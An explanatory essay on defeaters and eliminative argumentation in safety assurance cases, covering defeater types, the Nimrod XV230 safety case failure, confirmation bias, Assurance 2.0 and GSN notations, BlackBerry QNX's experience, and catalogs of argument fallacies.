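# Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Safety Assurance, and Their Use on Claims That AI Systems Are Safe

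## Assurance cases and the three kinds of defeater

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms write safety cases to convince regulators, and themselves, that a system is fit to operate. Since 2024, researchers and AI developers have begun to write them for AI models. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of the argument. Eliminative argumentation is a method of building confidence in a claim by listing its defeaters and removing them one by one.

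Accidents prompted much of the early use of safety cases. The British nuclear industry adopted them for plant designs after the Windscale accident of 1957, and the offshore oil industry followed after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Early cases were narratives about a design. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) traces the explicit argument to the late 1970s, when British engineers were preparing a case for a reactor with a computer-based shutdown system and found no good way to include the computers. They began to require an argument that explained how the evidence met the safety goals. Authors still wrote it as ordinary prose, and researchers who studied industrial cases in 1995 reported that a convincing argument was often present but hard to find.

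### Claims, steps and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false. An assurance case has one claim at the top, evidence at the bottom, and argument steps in between, each of which justifies a claim from evidence or from smaller claims below it. For example, an author might split the claim "the brakes will stop this car" into two smaller claims: the hydraulic system carries pressure from the pedal to the wheels, and the pads grip the discs. Test results would go under each. The split works only if nothing else matters to stopping the car. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, call this kind of further claim, which justifies the step itself, a sideclaim. This sideclaim is false, because the tyres matter too, and a reviewer is much more likely to notice that once somebody has written it down. In Rushby's aviation example, an author who shows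 that a component is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two is assuming that there is no fourth mode.

Two graphical notations for assurance cases are common. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the British firm Adelard, links claims, arguments and evidence, with room for a long written justification at each step. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, differs mainly in its shapes and the direction of its arrows, and its users emphasize the overall structure more.

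An assurance case differs from a checklist because it includes an argument. DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software but does not explicitly explain why meeting them makes the software safe. Whoever writes an assurance case chooses the evidence and must explain why it is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that a case can only set out reasons that were part of the system's design. They warn that writing a case after the fact may be infeasible for systems that use machine learning, which lack the structure that could supply such reasons.

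### Why a conclusion can fall while its evidence stands

Much good reasoning about the world falls short of proof. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the American philosopher Pollock calls an argument defeasible when further information can force someone to withdraw its conclusion without withdrawing its premises, and he calls that information a defeater. For example, someone who has seen a number of swans, all white, concludes that every swan is white. When she sees a black swan in Australia, she has to give up the conclusion, even though the swans she saw earlier were white. Deductive arguments are not defeasible, because nobody can rationally reject the conclusion of one without also rejecting a premise.

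Assurance cases are defeasible in the same way, because testers cannot run every path through a program of even moderate size, and nobody knows everything about the setting in which a system will operate. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) write the inference as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim, and each letter after "unless" is a defeater. The dots stand for exceptions nobody has thought of yet. Goodenough and his colleagues hold that the list is never complete, because a system's surroundings change and people use it in ways its designers never imagined.

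Rushby proposes confining this doubt by making every step from lower claims to a higher one deductive, so that uncertainty enters only where evidence supports the lowest claims. He and Bloomfield argue that any looser step "harbors an anonymous doubt", and their sideclaims are largely a way to name that doubt. Rushby calls the proposal radical and says its feasibility in practice remains to be seen. It also moves doubt more than it reduces it. Adding the sideclaim "the analysis found every hazard" makes the step deductive, but a later accident could still reveal a hazard that the analysis missed.

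### Rebutting, undercutting, undermining

Pollock distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the conclusion is false. If the conclusion is that all swans are white, a black swan is a rebutting defeater. So is a report from Herbert, an ornithologist, that not all swans are white, even though ornithologists can be wrong. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion, but not a reason to think that the conclusion is false. The standard example is in Pollock's *Justification and Defeat* (1994). An observer concludes that an object is red because it looks red, then learns that red lights are shining on it. Red light can make other things look red, so the object's appearance no longer supports the conclusion. The object may well be red, though, since red things also look red under red light.

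Goodenough and colleagues use a third kind, the undermining defeater, which they credit to the argumentation theorist Henry Prakken. It is a reason to think that the evidence, or some other premise, is unreliable. Pollock held that his two kinds were enough to describe all defeat. That makes sense within his scheme, where nearly every premise is the conclusion of an earlier inference, going back to perception, so an attack on a premise is an attack on an earlier inference. Safety case writers do not trace their premises back that far. They stop at a test report or a log, and a reviewer who distrusts the report needs a way to record that doubt.

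In the brake example, suppose the evidence is a printout from Monday, when a garage ran the car on a brake tester and measured full force at every wheel. If the brake fluid has since leaked away, the claim that the brakes will stop the car is false. The leak is a rebutting defeater, even though Monday's measurement was accurate. Now suppose there is no leak, but today's trip involves pulling a loaded trailer down a long mountain road. Brakes can overheat on such a descent and lose much of their force, and a short test on cool brakes doesn't measure this effect. This is an undercutting defeater, because the printout is accurate and the brakes may hold, but the printout doesn't establish that they will. If the garage instead mixed up its paperwork and the printout belongs to a different car, the mix-up is an undermining defeater, though the brakes may still work.

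Sorting defeaters is useful because each kind needs a different repair. The leak needs a mechanic, the mountain road needs a different test, and the mixed-up printout needs the same test again. In the last two cases, the car may be as safe as it ever was, but its owner has lost the reason for thinking so. Goodenough and colleagues treat it as irrelevant to confidence whether a defeater would make the claim false; they care only whether a reason for doubt remains. That seems right for deciding whether to drive, but when deciding what to fix, it is important to know whether the problem is in the car or in the argument that it is safe.

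The boundaries between the kinds of defeater are not sharp. Goodenough and colleagues reserve "rebutting" for information that makes the claim certainly false, while Pollock admits weaker reasons such as Herbert's word. A neighbour's report of a puddle under the car would not qualify under the stricter definition. Pollock's definition suits safety work better, since early warnings are seldom proof. Undermining and undercutting also overlap. In a medical device keypad example, *Eliminative Induction* classes "the reviewed design is not the current design" as undermining and a shortage of user trials as undercutting. But a review of last year's keypad may still be accurate about that keypad, and one could as easily say that it fails to support a conclusion about this year's, which would make the doubt undercutting. The answer depends on whether the premise was written as "a review found no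 ambiguity" or "a review of this keypad found no ambiguity". The label matters little, provided somebody has written the doubt down and attached it to the right place in the argument.

### What the authors of the Nimrod safety case missed

On 2 September 2006 the Royal Air Force lost Nimrod XV230, a maritime patrol aircraft, when it caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, drawn up by BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the extracts on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's page *The Nimrod Review*. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000.

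Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the independent inquiry, published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Two of these were the Cross-Feed/SCP duct, which carried hot air from the engines, and a modification that let the aircraft refuel in flight. He concluded that proper skill and care would have revealed both fire risks and prevented the loss (quoted in Parallel Project Training, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*).

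Haddon-Cave blamed the failure on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years, in a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. As an argument, this has evidence (30 years of flying), a claim (the aircraft is safe) and an unwritten step from one to the other. The obvious undercutting defeater for that step is that a fleet can fly for decades with a serious fire risk if the conditions for a fire have not yet come together. Haddon-Cave described the design flaws as having lain dormant for years. The flying record was true, but it did not show that the aircraft was safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his reminder that safety cases "are about managing risk, not assuming safety".

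It is less clear how much of this to blame on the method. Haddon-Cave also found "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism", which no style of argument can fix. The case also failed despite having QinetiQ as independent adviser.

### Confirmation bias, and a job for a breaker

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticises safety cases for more than poor workmanship. She argues that an author whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is safe. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek information that confirms a hypothesis over information that would refute it. She thinks the bias can spread to the regulator as well. Andrew Rae summarised her worry in a mailing-list thread, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), saying that the regulator slips into the mindset of the people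 presenting the evidence when it ought to be their adversary.

The way assurance cases are written gives her some support. As Goodenough and colleagues describe the work, people writing an assurance case start from a single claim and gather evidence to support it, whereas detectives can weigh several suspects against one another. The arguments are also typically huge, and Rushby doubts that people can assess them reliably at that size. Even supporters of safety cases largely accept that bias is a problem. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections because they rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, but they find the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and reports that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free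 of the bias.

Peter Ladkin, replying to Rae, questioned whether confirmation bias is such a big problem, asking why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs for the American regulator do not suffer badly from it. The question is fair, but civil aviation is not a good test, because its software has a common guideline that committees from across the industry have revised since 1982. Rushby is concerned instead with a custom case for a single system, which perhaps nobody reads apart from the developers and the certifier.

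Leveson also claims that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". Rushby reports that reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of the switch to safety cases. Both claims could be true, since a dangerous industry can improve a great deal and remain dangerous. Neither comparison separates the effect of safety cases from the effects of other differences.

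The bias seems real, and the most promising response is to build opposition into the case. Haddon-Cave himself did not want safety cases scrapped. In his statement *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. Rushby wants several reviewers with different points of view to go through the argument step by step, propose plausible defeaters for each step, and check that the argument withstands them, much as engineers search a design for hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby ask developers to do the same as they write, and to keep a record so that later reviewers can see which doubts have been raised and answered. This doesn't guarantee sincerity, since a team convinced that its aircraft is safe can produce feeble defeaters as easily as feeble evidence, but an outsider can read the list and notice what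 is missing.

In alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, a "builder" proposes a scheme and a "breaker" looks for a case in which it fails. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, look for counterexamples to their own proposals this way. One person can play both parts, though Leveson's argument is a reason to use two. In an assurance case, a defeater records the breaker's objection to a specific part of the argument. In the software that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, the breaker attaches a red node to the disputed claim, step or piece of evidence. The objection can start as vaguely as "I think there is something wrong here", and investigation sharpens it into a statement that can be true or false, such as "the justification for this argument step is inadequate". If the developers and the evaluators cannot agree about it, each side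 can write out its own supporting argument. A breaker on the Nimrod project could have attached a node to the step that inferred safety from 30 years of flying, and the builders would have had to answer it in writing or inspect the duct.

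## Building an argument by eliminating doubts

A breaker who writes down objections as they occur to her can leave large parts of an argument untouched. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, at the Software Engineering Institute of Carnegie Mellon University, devised a procedure that takes her through all of it. They called it eliminative induction in 2012 and 2013, and eliminative argumentation in their full report of 2015. The steps that Goodenough and colleagues describe come to this:

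1. State the claim.
2. List its rebutting defeaters, the ways in which it could be false. Each starts with "unless".
3. For each of these, find evidence that would remove it, or a smaller claim that would.
4. List the undermining defeaters of that evidence, the ways in which it could be wrong. Each starts with "but".
5. Write out the inference rule, the usually unspoken "if this evidence holds, then that claim is true". List its undercutting defeaters, the conditions under which the rule would fail. These also start with "unless".
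6. Do the same for every new claim and piece of evidence, until each branch reaches an ending.

They find it useful to look for defeaters before working out how to remove any of them. That seems wise, since an author who starts from the evidence she already has will tend to think of the doubts it answers.

A branch has no logical end, because somebody can always doubt the latest answer. Goodenough and colleagues stop when they think further argument would add no confidence. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) uses four marks, called terminators, for the end of a branch. "OK" means the team accepts a piece of evidence without further doubt. "Residual" means nobody has refuted a defeater but the team accepts it, ideally with a written reason why the risk is tolerable. "Unavailable" means the argument relies on evidence the team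 doesn't have yet, and "undeveloped" means nobody has worked on that part. A case with either of the last two marks is unfinished.

### A light that should turn on

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) uses the example of an electrician who has just installed a light and wants assurance that it works. The paper divides the possible faults among the bulb, the switch and the wiring. Goodenough and his colleagues' procedure works well on this example.

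The claim is that the light turns on when someone flips the switch. It has three rebutting defeaters, "unless the bulb is faulty", "unless the switch is faulty" and "unless the wiring is faulty". Suppose an electrician tried the bulb in a working lamp an hour ago, and it lit. This evidence has the undermining defeater "but she may have tried a different bulb". She used a pen to mark the bulb she tested, and the mark is on the bulb in the socket, so this branch ends in "OK". The inference rule is that a bulb that lit an hour ago is not faulty now. It has the undercutting defeater "unless the bulb broke on its way to the socket". She can't rule that out, but replacing a dead bulb is cheap and harmless, so she accepts the doubt and marks it as residual.

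For the switch, she has a meter reading showing that it closes the circuit. The meter may be broken, but it gave the right reading on a plain piece of wire a minute earlier, so this branch also ends in "OK". The rule that a switch works if it closes the circuit is close to a definition, so she doesn't raise a doubt about it. For the wiring, she is relying on an inspection due on Thursday, so she doesn't have that evidence yet.

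The remaining rule joins the three branches to the top claim: if the bulb, the switch and the wiring are not faulty, the light turns on. Its undercutting defeater is that something else, such as a tripped circuit breaker, could keep the light from turning on. Nobody has looked into this, so she marks it as undeveloped. Every branch now has an ending, but the argument doesn't yet support the claim because she still needs Thursday's inspection and a check of the breaker.

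She could instead flip the switch. If the light came on, that would settle all of these doubts at once, at least for today. Eliminating doubts one by one is for claims that nobody can test so directly, such as the claim that a reactor will shut down safely in any emergency.

### What the procedure added to the keypad case

Goodenough and colleagues tried the procedure on an ordinary safety case they had written earlier for the keypad of a medical device. The top claim was that the keypad's design would not lead people to enter wrong values. They considered three ways it might: someone could press two keys at once, different users could read the markings differently, or a single press could register twice. The ordinary case offered only two pieces of evidence about the markings, a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that showed no user errors.

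Once they had written out the inference rules, they had six doubts at the ends of the branches for the markings. The experts might not have reviewed the current design, or their review might have been deficient. The logs might be inaccurate, there might have been too few trials to cover every confusing situation, the users might have been untypical, or the conditions might have been untypical. In their example they treat the first four doubts as removed and leave open the two about users and conditions. The keypad and the evidence were the same as before, but a reader of the ordinary case would have had to think of both open doubts unaided. If the people in the trials were all young engineers at a desk, for instance, the logs could be accurate and still be a poor guide to how tired nurses would use the keypad at night.

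The example also shows how much a terminator depends on judgement. Goodenough and colleagues remove the doubt about a deficient review by claiming that the reviewers followed accepted practices, and they end the branch there because they don't doubt that claim. A more suspicious reader might ask who checked that the reviewers did so. The map can't settle that disagreement, but the reader can mark on it exactly where they disagree.

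### Evidence counts for the doubts it removes

Francis Bacon proposed eliminative induction in 1620 as a way to establish a scientific theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. L. Jonathan Cohen developed the idea in the twentieth century, and Goodenough and his colleagues adopted his way of grading confidence by how many of the known doubts have been removed. They conclude that a successful test adds no confidence until somebody can name the doubt it eliminates.

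In their 2012 report, Goodenough and colleagues illustrate this with a program made of four blocks of code. They consider only gross errors, which make a program fail every time it runs the faulty block. Each block has one rebutting defeater. A single successful test runs through three of the blocks and removes their defeaters. By their standard, a second successful test along the same path would be worthless, while a successful test of the fourth block would remove the last rebutting defeater, even though each would add one to a count of successful tests.

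The rule is too strict if taken literally. A smooth flight is some evidence that an aircraft is sound, even if nobody wrote down beforehand what the flight might refute. The rule makes more sense as a discipline for authors, because it stops them from piling up test reports without explaining what they are for.

Many doubts about evidence recur across projects. For tests, the 2012 report lists a wrong verdict on whether the program passed, results from an older version of the system, and mistaken records of which code the test ran. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) lists common doubts about static analysis, in which a tool searches code for errors without running it. The tool may be unable to detect some errors, or someone may have used it incorrectly. A reviewer may have dismissed a warning about a real error, and some of the code may not have been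 analyzed.

Those four doubts are all undermining defeaters. Even if the analysis was flawless, the step from "no errors of this kind" to "the system is reliable enough" has undercutting defeaters, because static analysis does not detect timing errors or mistakes in the specification. The Software Engineering Institute's *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015) applies the same method to mathematical proof, raising doubts about the claim, the evidence and the inference.

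### Exact and exploratory defeaters

Bloomfield and colleagues name two different uses of a defeater in a case. An exploratory defeater is a doubt that someone attaches to a positive argument so that the team will investigate it. It isn't part of the argument's reasoning. Suppose the electrician has argued that her light is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all OK, and her colleague attaches the doubt "you tested the switch carelessly". If she refutes the doubt, her argument is as strong as she originally thought. If the doubt is sustained, she has to redo the test or change the argument.

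An exact defeater is the precise negation of a claim, and the author uses it as a step in the reasoning. Under the claim "the light is OK" she puts only the exact defeater "the light is not OK". Below that she lists the ways it could be true: a faulty bulb, a faulty switch or faulty wiring. If she refutes them all, and there are no others, then it is false that the light is not OK, and because two negatives cancel, the light is OK.

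Refuting a defeater establishes a claim only if the defeater is the claim's exact negation. Refuting "the bulb is faulty" doesn't establish that the light works, because the switch may be broken. Authors can easily get the negation wrong when claims are in ordinary English. The negation of "the train always stops at a red signal" is "the train sometimes fails to stop at a red signal", and an author who refuted "the train never stops at a red signal" would have shown only that it sometimes does. The software that Bloomfield and colleagues built for assurance cases requires the author to declare that a defeater is exact, but doesn't check the declaration.

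The positive and negative versions of the light argument are logically almost the same. The positive version needs the sideclaim that only the bulb, the switch and the wiring matter, while the negative version needs the claim that a light can be faulty only if one of those three is. An author who forgot about the circuit breaker would get both versions wrong. So any reason to prefer one version must come from how it affects the people who write and read it.

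### Three forms a team can choose

The original version of eliminative argumentation was wholly negative, in that an author could support a claim only by removing defeaters, never by splitting it into smaller claims. Diemert and colleagues drop this restriction because people find it useful in practice to break up a complex claim. They organise a case around doubt to counter confirmation bias, for which they cite the Nimrod safety case. They also want to show residual doubt to whoever has to accept the risk, and they object that traditional notations such as GSN cannot express it.

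They don't claim that listing doubts cures the bias. They think it replaces the question of whether the smaller claims fully support the larger one with the question of whether the case's writers have found all the doubts, which also needs an argument. A case phrased in negatives can also be hard to read. One defeater in the keypad example reads "Unless not all design errors relevant to keypad use have been identified". A reader has to work out whether that counts for or against the claim, and a large case could contain hundreds like it.

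Bloomfield and Rushby favour a positive argument with exploratory defeaters in Assurance 2.0, their method for writing and judging assurance cases. An author builds the argument from five kinds of block. A concretion block makes a vague claim precise, for instance by defining what "OK" means for a light. A decomposition block splits a claim into parts, a substitution block supports one claim with a different one, and a calculation block works out one quantity from others. An evidence incorporation block connects the argument to the outside world. The method also separates what a piece of evidence measures from the useful conclusion drawn from it. For example, an author who measures test coverage and concludes that the program contains no unreachable code must justify that step.

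A case in Assurance 2.0 is finished when no credible new information would change the verdict. The team must therefore refute every exploratory defeater or accept it as a residual doubt before closing the case. Bloomfield and colleagues regard active defeaters as temporary. If one is true, the case needs repair, and perhaps the system does too, so leaving it in the finished argument makes little sense. Their colleague Shankar argues more bluntly for a positive document, saying that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". Bloomfield and colleagues expect the layers of review in a regulated industry to remove most flaws and undue optimism, but they accept that contrary claims help counter bias.

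Evaluators may still want to see the debate, so the Assurance 2.0 software keeps refuted defeaters as commentary that readers can show or hide. A team that prefers a negative argument can still build one by placing an exact defeater near the top of the case.

The third form is the dialectic extension of GSN, part of the 2021 version of the GSN standard. The complaint that GSN has no place for doubt is fair for the basic notation, but less so for this extension. A reviewer draws a special arrow, called a "dialectic challenge", to a node or to the link between two nodes. A large X marks a goal or link that the challenge has refuted. GSN has no separate symbols for exact and exploratory defeaters, though an author can get the same effects informally. The standard relies on expert judgement to determine how far a refutation affects the rest of the argument, and assumes that the team will more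 often rewrite the argument at that point. This is the easiest form for a team that already uses GSN. But practitioners decide whether to keep old challenges in the final version, so a team could follow the standard and still hand over no record of its doubts.

The most important difference between the first two forms is how they treat a step that nobody has questioned. In the Assurance 2.0 software, a step counts as sound until somebody attaches a defeater to it, whereas in eliminative argumentation a claim warrants no confidence until somebody has raised and removed a doubt about it. A conscientious team would look for doubts anyway, and could reach much the same result with either form. The difference matters more with a complacent team, whose positive case could look clean because nobody had looked hard for problems, while its eliminative case would have obvious gaps or weak doubts. A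 reviewer who has reason to distrust the developer is therefore better served by the eliminative form, or at least by a positive case in which the old defeaters are still visible.

### Experience in industry

The most detailed account of a company changing its method comes from BlackBerry QNX, which sells an operating system certified for use in road vehicles. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) describes six rounds of assurance cases for the product between 2010 and 2016. Each time, the company wrote the argument in GSN, because external auditors expected it, and again as a Bayesian belief network, which links probabilities for the parts of an argument, to convince its own safety engineers. These cases satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, QNX instead used GSN with the eliminative method and asked its engineers to record every doubt they had about the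 system's safety.

The engineers removed most of the doubts they raised, but more than twenty turned out to be real procedural or technical problems that the earlier cases had missed. The company could fix the trivial ones immediately. For those that needed slower changes, it sent thirteen concession requests to the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. In a concession request, a company admits that it doesn't yet meet part of a standard and sets out a plan to fix this.

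One problem concerned static analysis, whose results QNX required programmers to publish whenever they put new code up for review. In earlier years the safety team had asked whether programmers followed this rule, and both the programmers and a check of random reviews indicated that they did. In 2018 the team asked instead whether anyone could think of a time when they had not. Some programmers then said it had bothered them for a while that, although they always published the results for the first version, they did not always do so again after revising the code at a reviewer's request. They had not thought this serious enough to report. Hobbs gives two other examples. The company did not always send customers the list of safety-related bugs on schedule, and the faults it injected into the core of the system for testing did not fully represent the random errors that occur in real use.

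This is encouraging, but it is one company's before-and-after account of its own work. The seventh look at a product might find new problems under any new approach, and Hobbs had already criticised ordinary GSN cases for their bias. He also concedes that an audit could have found all three of his examples without the eliminative method, though he notes that none did. He attributes the success mostly to the change of question. A safety team could ask its programmers the new question without drawing any defeaters, so the results are better evidence for asking people about exceptions than for the notation. Hobbs also reports a significant reduction in work, since QNX no longer needed the belief network. However, he gives no hours and his comparison is with writing two cases, so it doesn't show that an eliminative case takes less work than one ordinary case.

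Diemert and colleagues address a different practical problem. A team often has to write its case before all the evidence exists. In their approach, incremental assurance, the team includes the missing evidence in the argument, marks it as unavailable, and states in the inference rule how much confidence it would add. Their example is a sorting routine that may contain a defect. Code inspection and unit tests are finished, and together they justify moderate confidence that the routine has no defects. Under the rule, a formal proof would raise this to high confidence, but nobody has produced one yet.

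Diemert and colleagues also apply the idea to a fragment of an argument about air traffic control, drawing on a safety case that Raytheon Canada developed for a system it delivered to Nav Canada, the country's air navigation provider. Controllers give each aircraft a code that is supposed to be unique. If two aircraft in the same airspace share a code, the software could show one's altitude as the other's. One defeater is that an aircraft may arrive from elsewhere with a code already in use. The response is that the system will detect the duplicate and resolve it in time, and the evidence for detection comes from software tests, simulations and historical data. But the simulations may have covered too few conditions, and the analysis that would show their coverage is unavailable. They trace the resulting low confidence up through the argument and conclude that they can't remove the original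 defeater with high confidence.

A positive argument could have listed the same three kinds of evidence and looked complete. The example also shows how easily people confuse the terminators. Diemert and colleagues describe another doubt about the simulations, that the models may not represent the real system, as undeveloped in one place and residual in another. Anyone deciding whether to use the system needs to know whether the engineers have accepted a risk (residual) or have not yet examined it (undeveloped).

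Bloomfield and colleagues cite two accounts of other users applying the method successfully to larger systems: a 2020 paper by Diemert and Jeff Joyce on their experience as practitioners, and a 2023 paper on the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. It is harder to tell how widely the method has spread. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, writes that there is limited knowledge of how far practitioners have adopted methods for assessing confidence in a case.

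None of these accounts contains a controlled comparison with ordinary safety cases. A fair comparison would plant known flaws in a system and give it to two groups of engineers with the same evidence and time. One group would write an eliminative argument and the other an ordinary case, and the organisers would count the flaws each group found. It would be worth adding a third group that wrote an ordinary case but asked the QNX question, "can you think of any example" of the process failing, since asking that question might provide most of the benefit.

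## Finding doubts with hazard analysis and catalogs of known flaws

QNX's question brought out problems that its programmers already knew about. To find doubts that nobody has thought of yet, a team has to search the argument methodically, as safety engineers already search a system for hazards. A hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident, such as a hot-air duct running close to fuel. In their report, Bloomfield and colleagues say that a defeater is to an argument what a hazard is to a system. In an earlier manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby treat the search for defeaters as essential to evaluating a case, just as the search for hazards is essential to engineering. The later report leaves the search methods to a separate document.

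Hazard analysts search for problems systematically. In a Hazop (hazard and operability study), a team goes through a design part by part and applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "late", to each one. At a fuel line, "no" prompts the team to ask what happens if no fuel arrives. Someone looking for doubts about an argument can work the same way, going through each claim, step and piece of evidence and using a catalog of known flaws as the guide words.

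The two searches also help each other. Any hazard the analysts missed is a defeater of the claim that they found them all, and Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a defeater may reveal a hazard nobody had considered. But unlike a hazard such as a hot duct near fuel, many defeaters depend on how the author worded the claim, so the author can remove some of them by claiming less, without changing the system.

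### An order of search

Suppose a hospital's engineers claim that their backup generators will power the critical equipment whenever the mains fails. A reviewer can start at the top of the argument and work down:

1. The scope of the top claim. For how long will the generators supply power, and to which equipment? An hour of power is little use in a two-day blackout.
2. The completeness of each decomposition. The engineers have argued that the generators will start, carry the load and have enough fuel. They have forgotten the switch that transfers the hospital from the mains to the generators.
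3. Each inference. They argue that two generators are unlikely to fail together, but both draw fuel from the same tank.
4. Each item of evidence. The log of monthly tests is accurate, but each test lasted 30 minutes at a quarter of the full load.
5. Each assumption about the environment. The generators are in the basement, and a flood that cuts the mains could also drown them.

The order saves work, because there is little point in studying a test log that supports the wrong claim. Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate a scope problem with their argument about the electric light. The claim that the light is OK implicitly meant that it is OK now, and a reviewer objects that the bulb, the switch or the wiring may soon fail. The remedy is to state in the claim how long the light should last and under what use.

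Doubts about inferences are easy to miss when the evidence is good. In their safety case templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) consider five sensors that each detect 90% of the objects present (a recall of 0.9). If their errors are independent, a majority of the five will detect 99.1%. But if the developers trained all five on data that lacked some kind of object, all five may miss it. In the worst case, where the sensors always miss the same objects, the majority does no better than a single sensor. The 99.1% figure would then be wrong even if every measurement were accurate and the arithmetic correct, because it assumes independent errors.

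The *Assurance 2.0* manifesto recommends assessing evidence with confirmation measures, which grade how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To apply one, the reviewer has to ask how well the same evidence would fit the opposite claim. If the hospital's fuel tank contained sediment that clogs the filter on a long run, the generators would probably still pass a short test at light load. The test log is therefore weak evidence that they would keep running through a long blackout, and the reviewer now has a specific defeater to investigate.

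Assumptions about a system's environment need to be checked again whenever the system is deployed in a new one. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues list "hazards may vary" with the deployment among their ready-made defeaters, and suggest reviewing the hazard analysis before using the system anywhere new.

*LLMs as Judges* (2025), which develops prompts for automated review of assurance cases, uses a looser order. The reviewer identifies issues, suggests solutions, and then looks for defeaters. If there are no issues, the reviewer may skip these steps and explain why the case is perfect. That seems backwards, because a reviewer who sees nothing wrong at first glance has the most to gain from a systematic search.

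### Fallacies in three real safety cases

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006), an early catalog of flaws, grew out of an attempt to see how common bad reasoning is. Two of the researchers independently read three public safety cases, marked any reasoning that seemed faulty, and then agreed on which marks should stand. They counted 29 fallacies in nine pages of diagrams from a European plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft, 14 in two pages about the safety of European airspace as a whole, and 2 in a 22-page case for burying radioactive waste in Swiss clay. Both aviation cases were preliminary, and the reviewers judged the arguments, not the safety of the systems.

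The first aviation case claimed there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of its four premises only reported that somebody had specified various parts of the training, which doesn't show that the training was any good. The whole-airspace case argued that the airspace was safe because each region was safe. It did not cover what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next region, so it did not establish that the airspace as a whole was safe.

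The reviewers often disagreed. Their tallies add up to 45 fallacies, only 8 of which both had spotted. Part of the gap arose because one reviewer stopped marking a flaw that kept recurring, but they also noticed different flaws. In the first aviation case, each found two instances of misleading language, but not the same two. A third reviewer would probably have found more.

To build their catalog, Greenwell and colleagues started from five general lists of fallacies, the longest with 107 entries. They removed the fallacies they thought unlikely to appear in safety arguments and merged duplicates. This left 33 fallacies in eight categories.

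| Category | Entries | What is wrong with the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 2 | It assumes its conclusion, or defines a term so that the claim is trivially true |
| Diversionary arguments | 2 | Irrelevant material distracts from a weakly supported claim |
| Fallacious appeals | 6 | It relies on an irrelevant authority, custom or comparison |
| Mathematical fallacies | 5 | It misuses probability or statistics, for instance by relying on too small a sample |
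| Unsupported assertions | 3 | It states a claim without evidence |
| Anecdotal arguments | 5 | It shows that a claim holds in some circumstances but not in general |
| Omission of key evidence | 5 | It leaves out something it needs, such as how the parts interact |
| Linguistic fallacies | 5 | Vague or ambiguous words mislead the reader |

Greenwell and colleagues first tried sorting the fallacies by whether the premises were irrelevant, unacceptable or insufficient. They dropped this scheme because a reviewer would have to know what was wrong with an argument before knowing which category to check. Their eight categories mostly follow the type of argument, so a reviewer reading a statistical argument can turn directly to the mathematical fallacies. Greenwell and colleagues suggest checking first for circularity and for whether the premises are relevant, and watching for vague terms throughout.

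Two exclusions from the catalog matter more now than they did in 2006. Greenwell and colleagues left out fallacies about refutations because they thought refutations seldom appear in safety cases. An eliminative argument consists largely of refutations, so anyone reviewing one needs to supplement the list. They also assumed that safety arguments contain no deliberate deception, which is riskier when the reviewer has reason to distrust the developer. It is unclear how much the catalog helps. They planned controlled trials to measure whether it makes reviewers more accurate, but the paper reports no results.

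### Defeaters from published safety cases

The fallacy list is about reasoning, and it wouldn't prompt anyone to ask whether the basement floods. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, cast a wider net. They searched the literature from 2004 to 2024 for published safety arguments that came with defeaters, and found that many papers contained partial cases but no defeaters at all. After they added arguments of their own about small drones, they had six safety arguments from ten papers. Two of them independently gave each distinct defeater a descriptive label, a method called open coding. They then compared labels, merged those that overlapped, and grouped the results into seven categories. Nearly all of their examples concern drones:

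- Logical fallacies: the drone has flown successfully before, so all its parts must work.
- Contextual defeaters, in which operating conditions upset the argument: the pilot may miscalculate the length of the mission.
- Evidence validity defeaters: the tests that set the maximum wind speed may have left out turbulent wind.
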